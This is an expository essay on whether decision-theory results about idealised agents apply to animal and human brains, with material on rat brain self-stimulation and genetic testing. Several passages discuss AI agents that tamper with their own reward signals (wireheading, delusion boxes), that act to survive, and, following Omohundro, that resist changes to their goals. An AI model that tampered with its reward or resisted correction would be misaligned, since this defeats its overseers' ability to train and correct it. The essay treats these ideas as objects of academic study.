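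Both accounts predict that the dog will be quiet, but their predictions can differ if the owner throws the poker away while the dog watches. A dog that believed the poker caused the pain might bark again at once, but a dog with weakened connections would have to relearn to bark. A theorem about agents that revise their beliefs but keep their values could therefore describe the dog well until the poker is gone, and badly afterwards.

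### Six common conditions

Choice-level results have premises too. Proofs about toy agents often rely on some of these conditions:

- **Fixed terms.** The agent describes outcomes in the same terms throughout. Otherwise it may foresee an outcome to which its utility function gives no number.
- **Separate utility.** What the agent wants is separate from what it believes and how it plans. A proof can then give the agent new information and assume that its wants stay the same.
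- **Constant utility.** The utility function stays the same over the period. Otherwise the agent's later choices may undo the plan that the proof attributes to it.
- **Utility over the world.** The function scores what happens in the world, not the agent's inputs. Without this, a proof may only tell us what the agent will do to its own senses.
- **Maximising.** The agent takes the option with the highest expected utility. This lets the proof go from "this option is best" to "the agent will choose it".
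- **A separate environment.** The agent is not part of the world it acts on. Every action, including the ones it won't take, then has a definite result.

### When the agent's concepts change

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five places, so its utility function, which covers only the old four, has to be translated. De Blanc's program looks for a match between the new places and the old ones that makes the old and new models predict nearly the same sights and the same effects of moving left or right. In the best of ten runs, each end matched the corresponding old end, and the middle place matched each of the two old inner places with probability of about one half. The translated function gives 1 to the right end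 and 0 to everywhere else, as one would hope.

Other goals translate less neatly. If the agent's goal were to stand one step from the right end, the same match would assign a utility of 1 to the fourth place and about 0.5 to the middle one. The agent would then value the middle place about as much as an even chance of reaching its goal, even though nobody gave it that preference. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

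A utility function that scores an agent's inputs, as AIXI's does, needs no translation when the agent's theories change. It meets the condition of fixed terms, but it gives up utility over the world. A heating system whose goal is a thermometer reading of 20 degrees, for example, can succeed by warming the thermometer and leaving the room cold. Hibbard's compromise is to define the utility function on the agent's learned model. According to *Model-based Utility Functions*, such a function must take account of the agent's actions as well as its observations, because the agent learns the model from both.

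People seem to cope with some changes in how they model the world. *Embedded Agency* points out that we value things in high-level models of the world, such as people and houses, so learning quantum physics needn't change what we want. A result that assumes fixed terms may therefore apply to someone who takes up physics. Applying it to someone who loses her religion is less safe, since the things she valued may no longer exist in her view of the world.

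Abram Demski goes further in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. He questions whether a rational agent's preferences have to start from complete descriptions of the world, down to every particle, and whether a computer must be able to work out the utility of each one. He prefers a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the agent assigns values directly to events, such as having a picnic. If X and Y can't both happen,

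U(X or Y) = [ P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y) ] / [ P(X) + P(Y) ]

If a dry picnic is worth 8 and a wet one 2, and dry weather is three times as likely as wet, a picnic is worth 6.5 on average. The agent can calculate this without describing the rest of the universe.

Demski's main example is a button that is worth 10 if the agent ever presses it and −10 if it never does. No program can compute the utility of every possible history, because however many days have passed without a press, the agent might still press the button tomorrow. But the agent can still calculate an expected utility from its probabilities. If it gives a 50% chance to pressing the button this week, 30% to pressing it later and 20% to never pressing it, its expected utility is 8 − 2 = 6. If the week passes without a press, the chance of pressing it later becomes 60%, the chance of never pressing it becomes 40%, and the expected utility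 falls to 2.

Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function even approximately, but easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions, perhaps even at the level of neurons. If he is right, a proof that relies on scores for entire histories may not apply to a brain, but one that uses only the values of events might. A reviewer on the forum agreed that changing concepts are a real problem, but objected that Demski had not specified the language in which events are described or how observations change their values. The reviewer also doubted that we need utility functions that no computer can evaluate.

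### Beliefs, tastes and self-knowledge

Dai asked why human preferences should divide into beliefs and values. Expected utility multiplies a probability by a utility, and we may be able to infer only their product from someone's choices. Someone who buys flood insurance might think a flood has a 1% chance and would cost her 100 units of utility, or a 2% chance and would cost her 50, and the expected loss is 1 either way. Dai mentions Vladimir Nesov's more general observation that two probability functions can represent the same preferences as a probability function and a utility function, and that one can mix the two until neither clearly represents the beliefs.

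The division matters when the buyer gets new information. If she learns that the true chance is 1%, she should change nothing in the first case but value the insurance half as much in the second. Dai tentatively suggests that keeping beliefs separate saves computation, because only one of the two functions needs updating, and helps people share information. These are reasons for a brain to have the division, but they don't show that it does.

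An agent's utility function can also change over time. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) defines a "hedonistic" agent, which judges a future by the utility function it will have then, and a "realistic" agent, which uses its present function. If a pill would make an accountant love filing, a hedonistic accountant might take it because she would enjoy filing afterward, while a realistic one who hates filing would refuse. Before applying a proof about either agent to a person, we would have to know how that person judges such changes.

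Some changes of taste are compatible with a constant utility function. The rats that avoided salt and then sought it when their bodies lacked sodium fit a single constant function of both salt and sodium level. It is harder to find a constant function for someone whose hobby gradually changes what she enjoys. We could treat every stage of her life as a separate kind of outcome, but then the function could fit any behavior. An agent may also have no say in the change, like a teenager going through puberty. A proof about agents that choose whether to change their goals doesn't cover such cases. Hibbard made this point about an AI system he proposed, which would regularly redefine its utility function to keep up with human values.

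The assumption that an agent maximises matters most when a proof concerns extreme options. Suppose an agent has 10,000 plans, and its utility function wrongly gives the highest score to a terrible one. A maximiser will choose that plan. *Embedded Agency* discusses quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of their options. A quantilizer that uses the top 1% would choose the terrible plan one time in a hundred. The monkeys that chose between bundles of juice didn't always make the same choice either, so a result about which bundle an animal usually takes is safer to apply to a brain than one that requires the animal to find the best option every time.

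A brain is also part of the world it acts on. A drinker who decides to have a fourth glass affects her own judgment about the fifth. An agent's knowledge of itself can also cause problems. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that can take $5 or $10, knows its own program and acts on what it can prove. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the agent is going to take the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. The agent can find a proof of this statement and take the $5 because of it, which makes the statement true. People don't seem to have this difficulty, so we can't assume that the formal agent's failure applies to them.

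### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had already proved this in a note later printed as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). The result is choice-level because it applies to anything that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, however it does so.

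*Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, illustrates the proof with a $1 bet that makes a $1 profit if a horse called Red Rum wins. Suppose a bettor gives Red Rum a 60% chance and cares only about money. Betting has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = $0.20 and not betting is worth nothing, so she bets. Now suppose she can first hear a free tip, which is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss. She would give Red Rum an 80% chance if the tip forecast a win and a 40% chance if it forecast a loss.

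| | After "win" | After "loss" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet whatever the tip is | $0.60 | −$0.20 | $0.20 |
| Never bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Listen, then choose | $0.60 | $0 | $0.30 |

The tip is worth 10 cents because it lets her avoid a bad bet. If the two forecasts left her at 65% and 55%, she would bet in both cases and the tip would be worth nothing. It can't be worth less than nothing, because a bettor who listens can still do whatever she would have done without listening. In general, if E stands for the possible answers and a for the available acts,

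Σ P(E) · max_a EU(a | E) ≥ max_a Σ P(E) · EU(a | E)

The agent picks the best act for each answer on the left, but has to pick one act for all the answers on the right.

The proof uses each of the six conditions, and the bet shows how each could fail:

| Condition | What it means for the bettor | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | She already has a name for every result | The tip mentions a dead heat, which she had never considered |
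| Separate utility | Knowing the forecast doesn't change how good each result is | She enjoys races only when she has no idea who will win |
| Constant utility | She wants the same things after the tip | The tipster's excitement gives her a taste for gambling |
| Utility over the world | She cares about the money | She wants to hear that her horse will win, true or not |
| Maximising | She will use the tip well | Bad news makes her bet recklessly |
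| A separate environment | Listening has no connection with the payoffs | The bookmaker predicts who will listen and changes the odds |

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives a precise example of the last failure. A reliable predictor puts $2 in a white box if she expects you not to look out of the window, and otherwise puts $1 in a black box. You think the two predictions are equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you look, you become confident that she expected you to look, and you take the black box. Before you look, that box is worth 50 cents on average, so you do better not to look. The reasoning assumes that you judge acts only by what they cause.

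Ahmed and Salow describe a failure that isn't in the table. A clock without markings has one hand, which can point to any of 60 positions. A quick look narrows the position to three, so if the hand is at 53, the viewer learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. One bet pays $1 if the position is odd and another pays $1 if it is even, and each costs 60 cents. Before looking, she values each bet at 50 cents and buys neither. If the hand is at 53, two of the three remaining positions are even, so after looking she values the "even" bet at about 67 cents, buys it and loses. The same happens wherever the hand points. She can't correct for this, because she can't tell exactly which three positions remain.

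Good's proof assumes that the things one might learn don't overlap, but the viewer's possible observations do overlap. The example also depends on her treating the three positions as equally likely. If she were 80% confident in the middle position, she would buy the winning bet. So before we can apply even a choice-level theorem, we may need to know how a glance changes belief, which depends on how perception works.

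### People who don't want to know

Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, in *Information Avoidance*, review many cases in which people avoid free information that could improve their decisions, and mention that animals may do the same. One of the clearest cases is testing for Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disease. The child of a parent with the gene variant has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2011), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, report that a genetic test predicts the disease perfectly, is inexpensive and takes little time, but fewer than 10% of people at risk take it before they have symptoms.

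The result would matter to their decisions. People who know they have the disease behave quite differently from others when they decide about children, saving and work. Untested people are optimistic about their chances and mostly act as if they don't have it. Suppose a woman at risk can plan for a long life or a short one, with these utilities:

| | Without the variant | With the variant |
|---|---|---|
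| Plan for a long life | 10 | 2 |
| Plan for a short life | 5 | 4 |

Without a test, planning for a long life is worth 6 on average and planning for a short one is worth 4.5. With a test, she can choose the right plan in each case, and the average is (10 + 4)/2 = 7. By Good's theorem, she should take the test.

Now suppose that, compared with not knowing, a good result brings relief worth 1 and a bad one brings dread that costs 4. The test is then worth (11 + 0)/2 = 5.5, and she is better off without it. The condition that fails is separate utility. Schwarz writes it as

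U(A and S and E) = U(A and S)

where A is the act, S the state of the world and E what the agent learns. Planning for a short life with the variant is worth 4 to this woman if she doesn't know her result and 0 if she does. Schwarz's own example is someone who wants to read a crime novel for the suspense and would be worse off reading a plot summary first.

In this example, she declines the test only if dread outweighs relief by more than 2. Caring about her beliefs is not enough, because if relief added 2 to her utility and dread subtracted 2, they would cancel out on average and she would still take the test.

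Oster and colleagues explain their findings with a model of "optimal expectations", published by Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker in 2005. In that model, people hold beliefs that balance the pleasure of optimism against the harm from the mistakes it causes, so what a person wants also affects what she believes.

A defender of Good's theorem could count the woman's dread as a cost of the test. Ahmed and Salow define a free observation as one without anything the agent considers a cost, so on this view the test was never free and the theorem is still true. But then we could only find out whether the test was free by learning how she feels about knowing the result, and the theorem alone would not predict whether she takes it.

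The reasons people give partly support the dread explanation. *1993–2014*, a report on two decades of testing at a clinic in Genoa, found that the main reason against testing was the difficulty of accepting a bad result. But 65% of the 120 people who filled in the questionnaire gave a need to know as a reason for testing. They had all applied for testing, so they may differ from people who never do. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* also lists worries about the effect on children, which could lead even someone who doesn't mind knowing to decline.

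People can be far more willing to be tested for other diseases. In Norway, 126 of 128 people took a test for a gene variant that raises the risk of melanoma, according to *Uptake of genetic counseling, genetic testing and surveillance in hereditary malignant melanoma*. Doctors can watch for melanoma and treat it early, so the result is more useful. But these people had contacted the clinic themselves, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the disease.

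### Robust results and credible models

Idealised models can be informative even when no brain fits them exactly. *Embedded Agency* imagines a programmer who complains that a theorist's model would be far too slow to run. The theorist answers that the model doesn't need to run, because it is meant to explain something that faster programs also do. The paper accepts this defence but adds that a simplification can also remove the thing we want to understand. Studying AIXI may help us understand agents that roughly weigh hypotheses against evidence. It can't show us how to reason about a world larger than the reasoner, because AIXI never faces that problem.

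We can find out whether a simplification matters by changing it. The philosopher Michael Weisberg described this method, robustness analysis, in 2006. Researchers build several models with different false assumptions, check whether they all give the same result, and look for the structure that produces it. For example, many different predator-prey models imply that a poison killing both will make prey more common relative to predators. An ecologist can then expect this in a real lake without believing all the details of any one model.

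Good's theorem passes some of these tests. Graves proved in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that it still holds when the agent is unsure of what it has learned, as someone might be after seeing a cloth by candlelight. But according to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a bettor who can only put Red Rum's chance of winning between 40% and 70%. This seriously limits the theorem's application to brains, since few people have exact probabilities for most things.

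Ahmed and Salow conclude that part of the theorem holds despite their counterexamples. In their view, it is rational to make one's act depend on the answer to a question, and looking for the answer is rational only when it lets one do this. A device that always bought the winning bet on the clock would be worth having, even though looking at the clock is not worthwhile.

The same idea suggests a way to check whether dread alone explains why the woman at risk of Huntington's disease declined the genetic test. Suppose an adviser could read her result and adjust her pension without telling her the result, and she could never work it out from the changes. If dread were her only reason for declining the test, she should accept this offer, so refusing it would mean she had another reason.

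Even a robust result can be wrong if all the models behind it share a false assumption. Good and Graves use different rules for updating beliefs, but neither includes the pain that knowledge can cause, so their agreement is no evidence about someone who fears a test result.

In 2000 the economist Robert Sugden proposed a different reason to trust simple models. His example was Thomas Schelling's model of a city, in which people don't mind living in a mixed area but move if too few of their neighbours are like them. The city ends up sharply divided. Sugden argued that we reason from such a model to real cities much as we reason from one real city to another. The inference is reasonable if the model city is credible, meaning it could exist given what we know about how people behave.

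By this standard, Good's bettor is a credible model of a shopkeeper who checks the storeroom before ordering more milk, since she probably doesn't value her beliefs about milk for their own sake. The bettor is a much less credible model of a patient waiting for a diagnosis. Credibility is a weaker guide than robustness, because people may find a model credible only because it matches what they already believe. Someone who assumed everyone wants to know the truth would have found the bettor a credible model of the patient too.

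### From brains to machines

Inferences from brains to artificial agents have to meet the same demands. The easiest ones to defend are about what is possible, because a brain that does something proves that a physical system can do it, though not that a particular machine will. *Embedded Agency* treats people's ability to take the $10 as a sign that human decisions involve something theorists don't yet understand. De Blanc suggests finding out how people reinterpret their values when their view of the world changes, so that engineers can copy the method.

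Findings about people's choices apply only to machines that choose in the same way. If a classical chess program is offered a free and reliable report of its opponent's next move, it should use the report, because its utility function scores only the result of the game. A language model trained on human writing might well answer that it would rather not know its chance of having a disease. This would show that its answers resemble people's, but we would need other evidence to conclude that it has anything like dread.

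Similar names can make an inference about mechanism look safer than it is. Xu and colleagues, for example, called some units in language models "dopamine neurons". A language model's parameters normally stay the same while it writes an answer, so these units can't train it then the way dopamine trains a mouse. A finding about how dopamine drives learning doesn't apply to these units unless researchers find a part of the model that uses the units' signal to change the parameters.

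The source of an agent's rewards matters too. People usually stop eating when they are full, but a machine won't necessarily stop pursuing its goal once it has achieved enough. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, an animal stops eating because its body has a set point. A machine that receives a reward of 1 for every paperclip has no set point, and its thousandth paperclip brings the same reward as its first. An engineer who wanted it to stop at a thousand would have to write that into the reward.

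## Two toy-agent results applied to brains

A robot whose goal is to win at chess and a robot whose goal is to increase its win counter will play the same moves as long as winning is the only way to increase the counter. But Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, notes that the second robot could also run a small piece of code that increases the counter without playing. He calls this the equivalent of a rat pressing a lever to stimulate its own brain. The comparison is fair only if the rat's goal is more like the second robot's than the first's.

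### Scoring the signal and scoring the world

Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, after the wires in the rats' brains. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for each kind of agent. A reward agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

V_RL(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r

and a utility agent chooses the action with the highest value of

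V_u(a) = Σ B(s | a) · u(s)

Here B(s | a) is the probability the agent gives to state s if it takes action a, and B(r | s) is the probability it gives to observing reward r in that state. The first sum covers all states and rewards, and the second covers all states. The reward r doesn't appear in the second formula, so a utility agent gains nothing by changing what its reward sensor reports.

Suppose a chess robot has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing if it plays on. It could instead switch on a box that makes its sensors report a win, but then its clock would run out and it would lose. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

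| Action | Result on the board | Value to a reward agent | Value to a utility agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play on | Wins 60% of the time | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Switch on the box | Loses | 1 | −1 |

Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation in which an agent could move to any of 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four treatments of the reward signal: unchanged, sign reversed, fixed at −3 or fixed at 3. The reward agent always chose a state that fixed the signal at 3.

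A utility function over states of the world doesn't by itself prevent wireheading, because the number the robot's sensor shows is part of the state of the world. A utility agent that scores this number will use the box. Everitt and Hutter's proof covers only utility functions that ignore what the box does.

They also consider an agent that uses reward as evidence about what it should want, much as people often find out what they want by trying things and noticing how they feel. In one example, a chess robot assigns a two-thirds probability to losing being worth −1 and a one-third probability to it being worth 1. It can lose on purpose and make its sensors report a reward of 1. The robot would take that reward as proof that losing is good, so it gives the plan a value of 1 and prefers it to a neutral result, which would be worth 0.

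Everitt and Hutter prevent this by forbidding some actions. The robot may take an action only if the rewards it expects to observe match the rewards it would predict from its current beliefs about its goal. Losing is then worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, and the robot tries to avoid it. Nobody has shown that brains have a rule like this.

### Four agents and a delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) asks which of four idealised agents would deceive themselves if they could. All four are modelled on AIXI, but each tries to maximise something different. Each can use a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent's senses that replaces the agent's observations with whatever it chooses.

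The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to fix its reward at 1, the maximum, even if it isn't certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will start using the box by the time it is two thirds sure that it has one.

The goal-seeking agent uses the box too, because its goal is defined by what it observes. Its utility also halves with each step it takes to reach the goal. If the real goal is ten steps away, reaching it gives a utility of at most 1/1024. If the box can display success in three steps, using it gives an expected utility of 1/8 times the chance that it works, so even a 1% chance makes the box the better choice. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to make its observations easy to predict.

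Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box. It tries to rule out as many theories about its environment as possible, and learns little from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau describe many of their results as arguments rather than proofs.

Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a human drug user, but note that the agent can still reason and receive information about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them to the world. Ring and Orseau think this blindness is closer to the human case.

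Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to change the agent's program. An agent that can give itself maximum reward forever can't gain any more, but it could lose all of that reward if something changes its program. In a simplified case, they showed that the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* is more doubtful that reinforcement learners would act this way, because an agent that doesn't model itself can't protect its own hardware. But an animal that did maximise its reward over a long life should pause its lever-pressing often enough to eat.

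### Rats that stimulated their own brains

In an account reprinted on HedWeb's *James Olds* page, the psychologist James Olds recalled that he and his colleagues had planned to study a part of the midbrain that controls sleep. A National Academy of Sciences memoir, *James Olds* (1999), says he used a hand-held button to give a rat brief shocks to the brain and noticed that it kept returning to where it had received the last one. Olds and Milner (1954) reported the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area …*, a paper on rats. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the rats repeatedly pressed a lever for a brief pulse of current, about as often as for natural rewards. *Positive reinforcement induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey* (Bursten and Delgado, 1958) reported a similar effect in monkeys.

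*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviews the first years of this work. When the pedal in a rat's box did nothing, the rat still pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, because of where it was, and about five times an hour after that. When the pedal delivered current to a rewarding part of the brain, the rat pressed it at least 200 times an hour, and up to 7,000 times with the electrode in one part of the midbrain. In one experiment with 76 electrodes, rats sought stimulation at 36 sites and avoided it at 11.

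Hungry rats learned to run through a maze to reach a pedal, so they weren't simply stuck in a repetitive movement. By the end they ran as fast as hungry rats running for food. Their first run of the day took more than 100 seconds on the first day, about 50 on the second, 30 on the third and 12 on the fourth. They had not yet received any stimulation on those mornings, so something they remembered from earlier days must have made them run.

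Rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal. Well-fed rats seeking stimulation tolerated much stronger shocks than rats seeking food after 24 hours without eating. Olds estimated that the drive for stimulation was in some cases at least twice as strong as the hunger.

How long the rats kept pressing depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain seemed to have had enough after a while. One of them pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it could press for one hour or all day.

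### When the rats could have something else

A rat alone in a box with a pedal has little else to do. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave hungry rats one hour a day to press one lever for food or another for brain stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they would have starved. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the front of the brain, ate enough.

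A patient reward agent wouldn't starve this way, because eating would let it press the lever on many more days. A very impatient one might, since it would give almost no weight to those days. So the rats that starved weren't behaving like the long-lived reward maximiser that Ring and Orseau describe, at least in these conditions, but they may still have been maximising reward.

The time limit seems to have mattered. In 1964 Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer gave rats access to food, water and stimulation day and night for weeks, and the rats kept eating and sleeping. The quality of the alternative matters too. Kent Conover and Peter Shizgal found in 1994 that rats would give up weak stimulation for a strong enough sugar solution, and that they preferred a combination of sugar and stimulation to either alone. The rats therefore seemed to value stimulation and sugar on something like a common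 scale.

Electrodes activate many kinds of cell at once. In a 2018 study, Vincent Pascoli and colleagues instead used light to activate only dopamine neurons in mice whenever the mice pressed a lever. When some presses also brought a foot shock, about 60% of the mice kept pressing and the rest mostly stopped, even though all of them had the same access to the stimulation.

### Electrodes in people

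In the 1950s and 1960s the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in the brains of patients in New Orleans. One man had buttons that stimulated several parts of his brain, and he most often pressed the one for a site in the thalamus. He said it made him feel as if he was about to remember something but couldn't grasp it, and this made him irritable. He apparently kept pressing to try to recall the memory.

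In 1972 Charles Moan and Heath described another patient, B-19, whose brain they stimulated in an attempt to change his sexual orientation, an experiment now notorious for its ethics. When he could stimulate himself by pressing a button, he pressed it up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers took it away. They reported that he felt intense pleasure.

In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode implanted in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. She discovered that it also caused erotic feelings, and she came to use it all day. She neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

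These are a few striking cases, and doctors don't usually report patients who seldom press the button. Well over 100,000 people have since received electrodes for Parkinson's disease and other conditions, and compulsive use is rare among them. But surgeons usually place these electrodes in other regions, and patients normally can't trigger each pulse themselves.

### Wanting and liking

Norgren (2015) writes in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that Olds and Milner "brought pleasure into the brain". Kent Berridge, the psychologist who later studied salt-deprived rats with Mike Robinson, argued that the brain separates wanting from liking. Wanting, in his sense, is the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on behaviour, and liking is the pleasure of receiving it. By this distinction, a rat that pressed a lever 2,000 times an hour may have wanted the results without liking them, though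 it was natural to assume that it enjoyed them.

Berridge measured liking by an animal's licking and gaping rather than by what it works for. The salt-deprived rats showed these reactions, and human babies do too. In 1998 he and Terry Robinson reported on rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in their striatum. The rats wouldn't eat without help, but they still licked their lips at sugar as much as before. They seemed to still like the sugar without wanting it.

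Berridge and Valenstein had already found the opposite in 1991. Electrical current in the hypothalamus made rats eat eagerly, and the same rats would work to receive it. But it didn't make them lick their lips more at sugar, and if anything, they showed more signs of disgust. Facial movements are only indirect evidence of pleasure, but the results are hard to explain if one signal controls both eating and enjoyment.

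Heath's patient with the elusive memory also kept pressing a button without enjoying it much. Berridge has questioned whether even B-19 felt as much pleasure as Heath thought, because the reports describe urges more clearly than enjoyment.

In the reward agent's formula, r is both what the agent receives and what it tries to get more of. A brain may have one signal that trains it, another that attracts it to things, and a third that makes them pleasant. An electrode can raise one of these without raising the others. If a rat pressed a lever for current that made nothing more pleasant, it would only appear to be maximising its pleasure.

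### Whether a brain is a reward agent

Suppose a rat scores food at 5 and everything else at 0, and the current adds 100 to whatever score its brain is computing. Before it ever presses the pedal, the rat could imagine doing so, but it would score the result at 0 because there is no food, so it does something else. If it steps on the pedal by accident, its brain records a score of 100, and a forecast that learns from such scores will lead the rat back to the pedal.

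The rats found the pedal by accident and then returned to it day after day, which fits this account. Their behavior also fits a reward agent that learned about the current only by trying it, and an actor of the kind Turner describes, which need not want reward at all. Experiments on rats can't distinguish these possibilities, because nobody can tell a rat about the electrode beforehand.

A reward agent that read about Olds's rats and believed what it read would seek the same stimulation, even without having tried it. Most people who hear about the experiments don't, although those who receive stimulation sometimes can't stop. We would expect this difference if people judge new plans by what they care about now, such as their families or their work, while reward changes what they care about after they have acted.

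But people also have practical reasons to avoid an electrode. Brain surgery is dangerous and expensive, no reputable surgeon offers it for pleasure, and few people can imagine what the current would feel like. Many people do try drugs they have only heard about. So people's behaviour is evidence that they aren't pure reward agents, but not that they would always refuse a cheap and safe electrode.

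In 1974 Robert Nozick proposed a thought experiment that removes most of these practical reasons. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted while you floated in a tank, and he expected most people to refuse it. According to Everitt and Hutter, a reward agent would enter such a machine and a utility agent would not. But in 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in the machine all along and could now leave, and nearly half said they would stay. Some of the reluctance to enter may therefore be a preference for the life one already has rather than for reality.

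The two formulas also leave out a kind of reward that animals may have, which depends on what they believe about the world. Brian Tomasik describes an animal that feels relief when it comes to believe it is safe from predators, even if nothing it senses has changed. Like a utility agent, it would gain nothing by covering its eyes when it knows a predator is near. But an electrode could produce the relief directly, whatever the animal believed, and the animal might well learn to activate it.

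The first toy-agent result therefore applies to brains in a limited form. If a brain learns its forecasts from a signal, direct control over that signal can take over the animal's behaviour once the animal has experienced the effect. This happens in rats and in some people, though competing rewards and individual differences can prevent it. We can't apply the stronger prediction, that an intelligent agent will seek out its reward signal as soon as it understands that it has one, without evidence about how the brain evaluates plans it has never tried. That evaluation also determines whether the animal has utility over the world, as the condition requires. A brain could meet the condition when imagining a new plan but not when repeating an old one.

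### Why an agent would keep its goals

A person who refuses heroin because she doesn't want to become someone who lives for heroin is protecting her present goals. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect theirs, unless something counteracts the tendency. The argument has these steps:

1. The agent predicts the results of each action and scores them with its present utility function.
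2. One thing it could do is change its utility function.
3. If it did, it would afterwards act to satisfy the new function.
4. Those actions would usually satisfy the present function less well than the actions it would otherwise have taken.
5. The change therefore gets a lower score than leaving the function alone, and the agent rejects it.

Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that somebody tries to change so that it also plays checkers. Suppose the robot has time for 100 games a year and its present utility function scores 1 for each game of chess. After the change, it would play 60 games of chess and 40 of checkers, and its new function would also score 2 for each game of checkers. The new function would score that year at 60 + 80 = 140, but the present function scores it at only 60, compared with 100 for a year of chess,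 so the robot resists the change.

Hibbard proved a version of this in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent changes itself only if the change strictly increases the value of its future, according to its present function. It already follows the best policy by that function, so no change can increase the value. The proof also covers discounting, so the agent won't choose to become more or less patient. The increase must be strict because an agent that also accepted changes that left the value the same could alter its goals for situations it was sure would never arise, and later find itself in one.

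The result depends on which utility function the agent uses to judge the future. A hedonistic chess robot, like the accountant who would take a pill to love filing, would compare 140 with 100 and accept checkers. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* also defines an "ignorant" agent, which uses its present utility function but doesn't foresee that its actions could change it. This agent doesn't want to change its goals but may do so by accident, like a teenager who tries a cigarette out of curiosity.

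An agent that foresees a change to its utility function, and judges the change by its present function, may still sometimes want it. Omohundro gives three exceptions. An agent might have a strange goal that refers to its own utility function, such as "store the number zero here for as long as possible". It might delete parts of a large utility function to save memory. Or it might change its goals to influence someone else. Omohundro credits this last exception to Carl Shulman.

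Suppose a thief can take goods worth 10 from a trader, who would have to spend 15 to catch him. The trader cares only about money, so he wouldn't bother, and the thief knows it. If the trader came to value revenge at 20, and thieves could see this, he would chase any thief, so they would leave him alone. That would save him 10, so he has a financial reason to start valuing revenge. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that human anger works partly in this way, though people inherit the capacity for anger rather than choosing it to deter thieves.

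### A new goal or the same goal in a new state

Animals' wants change all the time, but many of these changes don't contradict the result, because they fit a constant utility function that includes the state of the body. The sodium-deprived rats' sudden taste for salt is one example.

Olds found changes of this kind in the desire for brain stimulation. At one current, a rat pressed the pedal about three times as much when hungry as when full. He also castrated rats and then injected them with testosterone. One of them responded to a current of 15 microamperes when its hormone level was high, but not even to 55 microamperes when the level was low. Olds repeated this cycle several times in the same rat, with the same result. Testosterone tended to reduce pressing at the electrode sites where hunger increased it.

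This change reversed whenever the state reversed, which is good evidence that the state is an input to a fixed rule. But distinguishing a new goal from a new state is useful only if the states are few and measurable.

We can learn more from how an animal prepares for a later state. If a rat's utility function gives salt a value of −4 now and 20 when its body is short of sodium, and the rat knows that a shortage is coming, it should store salt even though it now finds salt disgusting. It would have no reason to resist its future taste for salt, because its present function already gives salt a high value in that state. An agent that expected its goals to change would instead ignore what it was going to want, or try to stop its future self from getting it.

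In 2007 Sérgio Correia, Anthony Dickinson and Nicola Clayton tested this kind of foresight in western scrub-jays, which hide food for later. A jay that has just eaten a lot of one food normally prefers to hide another. The researchers made sure some birds were full of a different food when they recovered their stores. These birds learned to hide the food they would want at recovery, even though they had just eaten a lot of it. Their choices fit a fixed function that depends on how full the bird is of each food.

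People don't always do so well. In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack that they would receive a week later. Workers who would be hungry at that time were more likely to choose something unhealthy. So were workers who were hungry when they chose, however hungry they would be a week later. They were partly judging next week's snack by their current appetite, whereas an agent with a fixed, state-dependent utility function would have used only next week's appetite. When the snacks arrived and the workers could change their minds, many switched to an unhealthy one.

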